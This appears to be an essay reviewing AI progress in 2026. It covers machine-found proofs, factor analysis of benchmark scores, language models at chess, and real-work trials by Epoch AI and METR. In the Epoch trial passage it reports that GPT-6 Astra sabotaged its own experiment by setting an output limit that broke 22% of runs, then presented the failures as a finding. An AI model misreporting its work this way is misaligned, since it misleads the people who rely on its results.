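The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows how quickly people can work through a machine's proof. Anthropic posted its own version, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with the extent of human understanding labeled "some parts". Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that did not achieve the best running time. An even simpler refutation appeared a month later, and Cook (2026) describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

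Proofs by people often develop in the same way. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof as a student in 1985. He checked every step, but he writes that when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, "I had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. A person can therefore verify a proof without understanding it, as Lean does, and come to understand the theorem later.

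People can already explain some of the work on fluids. After a phone call with Buckmaster in September, Tao (2026) described the idea behind Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof that solutions to the frictionless Euler equations can blow up when a force is applied. Buckmaster and Alpöge repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, and the process then repeats at a smaller scale. They used a good deal of AI for the proof, but had spent weeks reworking it.

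In November, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. A proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force came first because it was readable. The Navier–Stokes paper came second because it was clear in outline but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last. A first look suggested that it draws on much of modern number theory, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years. So although the 3-SAT proofs are encouraging, they don't show that people will manage the same with 17 million lines.

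AI may also help with that work. In October, Tao asked readers to use AI to explore a new argument and so improve human understanding of it (*An experimental AI-math challenge*, 2026). The argument rules out Siegel zeros, which would have been exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

### How the results differ from Deep Blue's

Deep Blue's reputation rests on six games that nobody can repeat. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can recheck the Riemann code, and mathematicians can keep building on the theorem.

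The systems are also much more general than Deep Blue, since Claude and OpenAI's models can converse and write programs. Pagel compares them, when they work on a hard problem, to a research team. The models draw on published mathematics, propose a strategy and split it into smaller claims, while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. This involves a great deal of search, but it did not require separate machines for number theory and fluids.

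Tao points out, however, that the models depend on their training data, which consists of theories that mathematicians spent centuries organizing. An expert also guided Claude to the Riemann proof, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than most of the results that OpenAI released in October, which came from a single prompt.

Chess players kept playing after 1997, since much of the point of a game is playing it. De Toffoli and Duede reject the advice that mathematicians should do the same, because they don't accept that mathematics is a game a machine can win. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians teach, develop theories and decide which questions to ask.

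### Limits found in 2026

First Proof, an independent project, tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never been online, so a model can't have memorized them. Tao reports that in its second round, expert referees accepted a solution from at least one of four AI systems for seven of the ten problems. The systems used models available in May, before the most famous results, so the newest systems would probably do better.

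AI-assisted searches for unusual elliptic curves made a different kind of limited progress. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, the searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. But they used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

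AI has been better at finding proofs than at explaining them. In August, Alpöge released a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, that settled an old question about the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very poorly written. Readers made similar complaints about the 712 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Idrissi finds that models write paragraphs about elementary details and mention the main point only in passing. He has also seen little evidence in his own work that they can build a theory or decide which results a paper should be about.

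New theorems do not always have practical uses either. In the running time for 3-SAT, the fraction that multiplies n equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still about 0.66 when n is 2^100, which is far more variables than any computer could store. These figures use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the one people already use.

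Tao says that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even with massive computation. One of them is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow believes that settling it will require new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could even fill in the details of his proofs, and he has now given up predicting what it will prove next.

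## Whether success on one test predicts success on others

Early researchers expected a champion chess machine to have broad abilities, and Hofstadter still expected this in 1979. They were generalizing from humans, since a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists have measured how far this holds for chess. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same statistical methods to language models, which are tested on hundreds of tasks.

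### Chess and other abilities in people

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled the studies that had measured both. The average correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was similar across the broad abilities tested, at 0.24 for solving unfamiliar problems, 0.22 for acquired knowledge, 0.25 for short-term memory and 0.24 for mental speed.

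The correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so differences in cognitive ability go with only about 6% of the variation in chess skill. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen players will also have the higher test score about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The correlation between cognitive ability and chess skill was only 0.14 among ranked players. This may be partly because ranked players are all fairly strong, which leaves less variation to explain. Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability matters most among young players and at lower levels of skill. They also found that chess skill was more strongly linked with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or visual and spatial ability (0.13), which is surprising because chess is played on a board.

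Chess may require planning, memory and reasoning even if chess skill has a low correlation with intelligence. Nearly everyone has these abilities, so they may explain little of the difference between one player and another. But a low correlation does mean that a person's chess rating was never a good measure of their intelligence.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review of training in chess, music and memory, reports that chess players outscore non-players by half a standard deviation in overall cognitive ability. This means the average player scores higher than about 69% of non-players. The gap may exist because chess improves cognitive ability or because people with better test scores are more likely to take up the game.

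Experiments with chess lessons can separate these explanations. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores in Danish schools, cites Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's meta-analysis of 24 studies, which covered 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on cognitive and school tests, which puts their average pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group.

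Most of those studies compared chess with ordinary schooling, so the pupils may have gained from doing something new with an enthusiastic teacher. Sala and Gobet therefore ran two experiments, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, in which some pupils learned another game instead, checkers in the first and Go in the second. The chess pupils were not significantly better at mathematics than the other pupils in either experiment. The second experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but together the results suggest that chess attracts able people more than it improves ability.

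People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A person uses the same memory and attention for chess as for arithmetic, and may have had parents or schools that encouraged both. Deep Blue lacked whatever causes this correlation in people. Its chips had no use outside chess, so the correlation gave no reason to expect the machine to succeed at other tasks.

### A common factor in model scores

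Language models are different because the same network answers legal questions, writes programs and solves equations. Improving the network, for example with more training data, can raise its scores on many tests at once.

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such a shared cause. Psychologists developed it after Charles Spearman noticed, in 1904, that pupils' marks in unrelated subjects rose and fell together. In its simplest form, the method assumes that each score has two parts:

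score on test *j* = λ_j × g + a part specific to test *j*

Here g is a general factor that all the tests share, and λ_j, the loading of test j, measures how strongly scores on that test depend on g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The analyst starts with the correlations in the data and finds the loadings that best reproduce them.

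A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the scores it accounts for. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the share of the total variation. Random scores also produce some factors by chance, so researchers analyze random tables of the same size and usually keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than 95% of the random ones.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on 10 well-known benchmarks. Only one factor explained more of the variation than would be expected from random data. It accounted for 75%, whereas the first factor in large sets of tests given to people usually accounts for 40% to 50%. Every benchmark had a loading, or correlation with the factor, above 0.76. If this factor explains all the correlations between benchmarks, any two of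 them must correlate at more than 0.76², or about 0.58, which is far above the 0.24 correlation between chess skill and cognitive ability.

The pattern extends to tests of creativity. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), 83 models did creative tasks in six areas, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in their scores (an eigenvalue of 4.89). The result barely changed when the researchers left out storytelling. But the factor's share was 85.5% on tasks graded by language models and 73.6% on tasks graded by formulas. The two sets of tasks differed, so the comparison is not exact, but some of the common factor may come from language models favoring the same polished style in every task they grade.

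Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three did better than chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) kept five factors, and six when it analyzed what remained of the scores after an earlier adjustment. These results are compatible with one large factor and several small ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, also publishes separate scores by subject, which show the same pattern. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

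The percentages also depend on the method. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) warns that principal components, a common substitute for factor analysis, mix variation shared across benchmarks with noise specific to each one. Even if six tests had nothing in common, the largest component would account for at least a sixth of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* used factor analysis and still found a single dominant factor, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 against 1.79 for random data. For benchmarks of economically useful work, however, it reports that tests of structure like this one disagreed with tests of prediction, so a benchmark's place in the statistical pattern does not settle what its scores can predict.

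### What the common factor might be

A strong common factor may reflect something other than an ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date and size could similarly make language models' scores on different tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a table in which nearly all scores improve from older models to newer ones. The table has large gaps, since nobody runs the old benchmarks on new models and the new benchmarks did not exist when the old models came out.

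Even if the factor is mostly general progress, it is useful for some predictions. Someone who knows only that a new model is much better at mathematics can reasonably expect it to write better programs too. But training a model on mathematics may not improve anything else. That would require transfer, where ability gained on some tasks produces success on new kinds of task. A table of correlations can't show whether transfer took place, because developers usually improve training for many subjects at the same time.

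*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a model that could show how much each benchmark adds to the others. It attributes performance on each question to a general factor and a factor specific to that question's benchmark, and treats the two as unrelated. If a benchmark's specific factor is tiny, the benchmark provides almost no information that the others don't. The paper concedes that real abilities are probably related.

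The common factor also depends on which systems researchers test. If they added a hundred chess machines like Deep Blue to a hundred language models, the chess machines would have the best scores at chess and zero for reading. Chess and reading would then correlate negatively, although neither test had changed. The tiny networks that solved some ARC puzzles and could do nothing else would have a similar effect. So we can't infer from a strong common factor among language models that a new system shares it, especially one built for a single benchmark.

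### Language models at chess

Chess can also test the reverse, whether broad ability is enough to play chess well. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, but not mainly to play it. If broad ability were enough, the best models should play well.

General-purpose AI models played chess poorly in August 2025, when Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight of them. The models had to play without a chess program, and a model that repeatedly proposed illegal moves lost the game. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games to OpenAI's o3 within eight moves because it could not find a legal move. o3 went on to win the final 4–0 against Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final and guessed that o3 had played at a rating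 of about 1,200 and Grok at about 800.

If Deep Blue's rating was about 2,680, the lowest plausible estimate, a player rated 1,200 could expect to score only one point against it in about 5,000 games. Yet o3 could write software and solve competition problems in mathematics despite its low chess rating, so broad ability doesn't guarantee skill at chess in a model any more than it does in a person.

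By October 2026, models had become much better at another difficult game, Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a long series of battles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, leading models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. The models had to read the screen and click the right things without human help.

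The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data probably included many guides to it. Epoch therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel, where that setting is easier, so knowledge of the original can't account for all of the models' success. The best human players still win far more often, about 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel.

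### What benchmark designers usually leave out

A high score on one test guarantees little about the next, so benchmark designers need to show what their benchmarks measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined how often they do, reviewing 445 articles that presented language model benchmarks at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing.

Many of the benchmarks were presented as tests of something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without an agreed definition of it. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, which matters when the differences are small. If one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 82%, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, treating the two results as independent, so the two-point lead could easily be luck.

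Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark is supposed to measure.
2. Measure that and nothing else, so that a model doesn't fail because of, say, an awkward answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. State the drawbacks of reusing an older dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
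7. Study the errors that models make.
8. Explain why the score is evidence of the ability.

Following such advice doesn't guarantee a valid test. Levesque had done much of what the checklist recommends years before it appeared, and his Winograd schemas still failed to measure common sense. The last recommendation is to give an argument, and a benchmark can meet it with one that later turns out to be wrong.

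### Paid projects and office tasks

A more direct check is to give models the work that the tests are supposed to predict. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) did this with 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had completed for pay. Each AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5, which did well on most written tests of the time, succeeded on 1.7%. The work was often of poor quality, and in about a third of cases it was incomplete or in an unusable form.

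In 2025, written tests greatly overstated how well models could do freelance work, but a year later the gap was smaller. Anthropic reported on 9 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on the same index, and gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The latter two had tied for first place on Epoch's index of benchmarks in October, so in their case equal test scores went with roughly equal results on paid work.

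The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% may exaggerate how much the agents improved at each part of a job. If every project had ten requirements, all needed for the client to accept the work, and an agent met each one independently with probability p, it would complete p^10 of the projects. That is about 2.5% when p is 0.69 and about 41% when p is 0.915. Real projects are not this regular, but the calculation shows how steady improvement in the parts can barely change the completion rate for a long time and then raise it sharply.

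Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, short research articles and plans for experiments, according to Mantell and Stewart. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A human employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it.

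A written test would hardly reveal some of the errors. In a trial experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean one.

This trial may understate what AI can do. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could now do it acceptably most of the time and the staff had partly automated it. If researchers remove every task that a machine masters, machines will always appear unable to do the job. Hong and colleagues report the removal openly, and there was only one. But anyone who follows such scores over the years will need to count the removed tasks.

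Epoch repeated the trial with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

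The 17-point difference is the clearest sign here of what a general score leaves out. Epoch's index separates the leading models from the weaker ones well enough, but an employer could not use it to choose between the top two. With so few tasks, however, a couple of bad results could explain much of the gap.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

On Epoch's tasks the models did better at programming and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe this division as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. Their evidence includes an experiment in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research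 and wrote papers about it that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected".

A plausible cause is that automatic rewards, which help train models on proofs, are harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research topic. Most benchmarks also favor checkable answers, so a common factor drawn from them may describe performance on checkable work very well without telling us much about other work.

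Evidence from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, complicates this picture. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on work that is difficult to score and found that they are improving there too.

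Models are starting from a low level on some tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for AI and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

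These findings are compatible, because performance on open-ended work can improve while the gap with checkable work grows, if checkable work improves faster. METR's results are evidence against the claim that progress on open-ended tasks has stopped, but Kapoor and colleagues don't make that claim. A single round of rejected papers shows only that a gap exists. To show that it is growing, Kapoor and colleagues would need to measure both kinds of work on the same scale over time. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

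Even on checkable tasks, the time horizon is harder to interpret than it seems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. It was therefore much easier for developers to raise the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This again fits Moravec's warning that human effort is an uneven guide to what is hard for a machine.

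In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with what companies report about their own use of AI. Estimates that extend METR's measure using Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than the benchmarks. That is probably part of the explanation, but the larger numbers are extrapolations and the companies chose different tasks, so the ratios combine forecast errors with a real difference between tests and work.

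AI can also speed up research without being able to do all of it. Newsroom America reports that earlier in November, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. People there can choose the questions, discard the bad ideas, and leave the long stretches of programming to the models, which are already good at that work.
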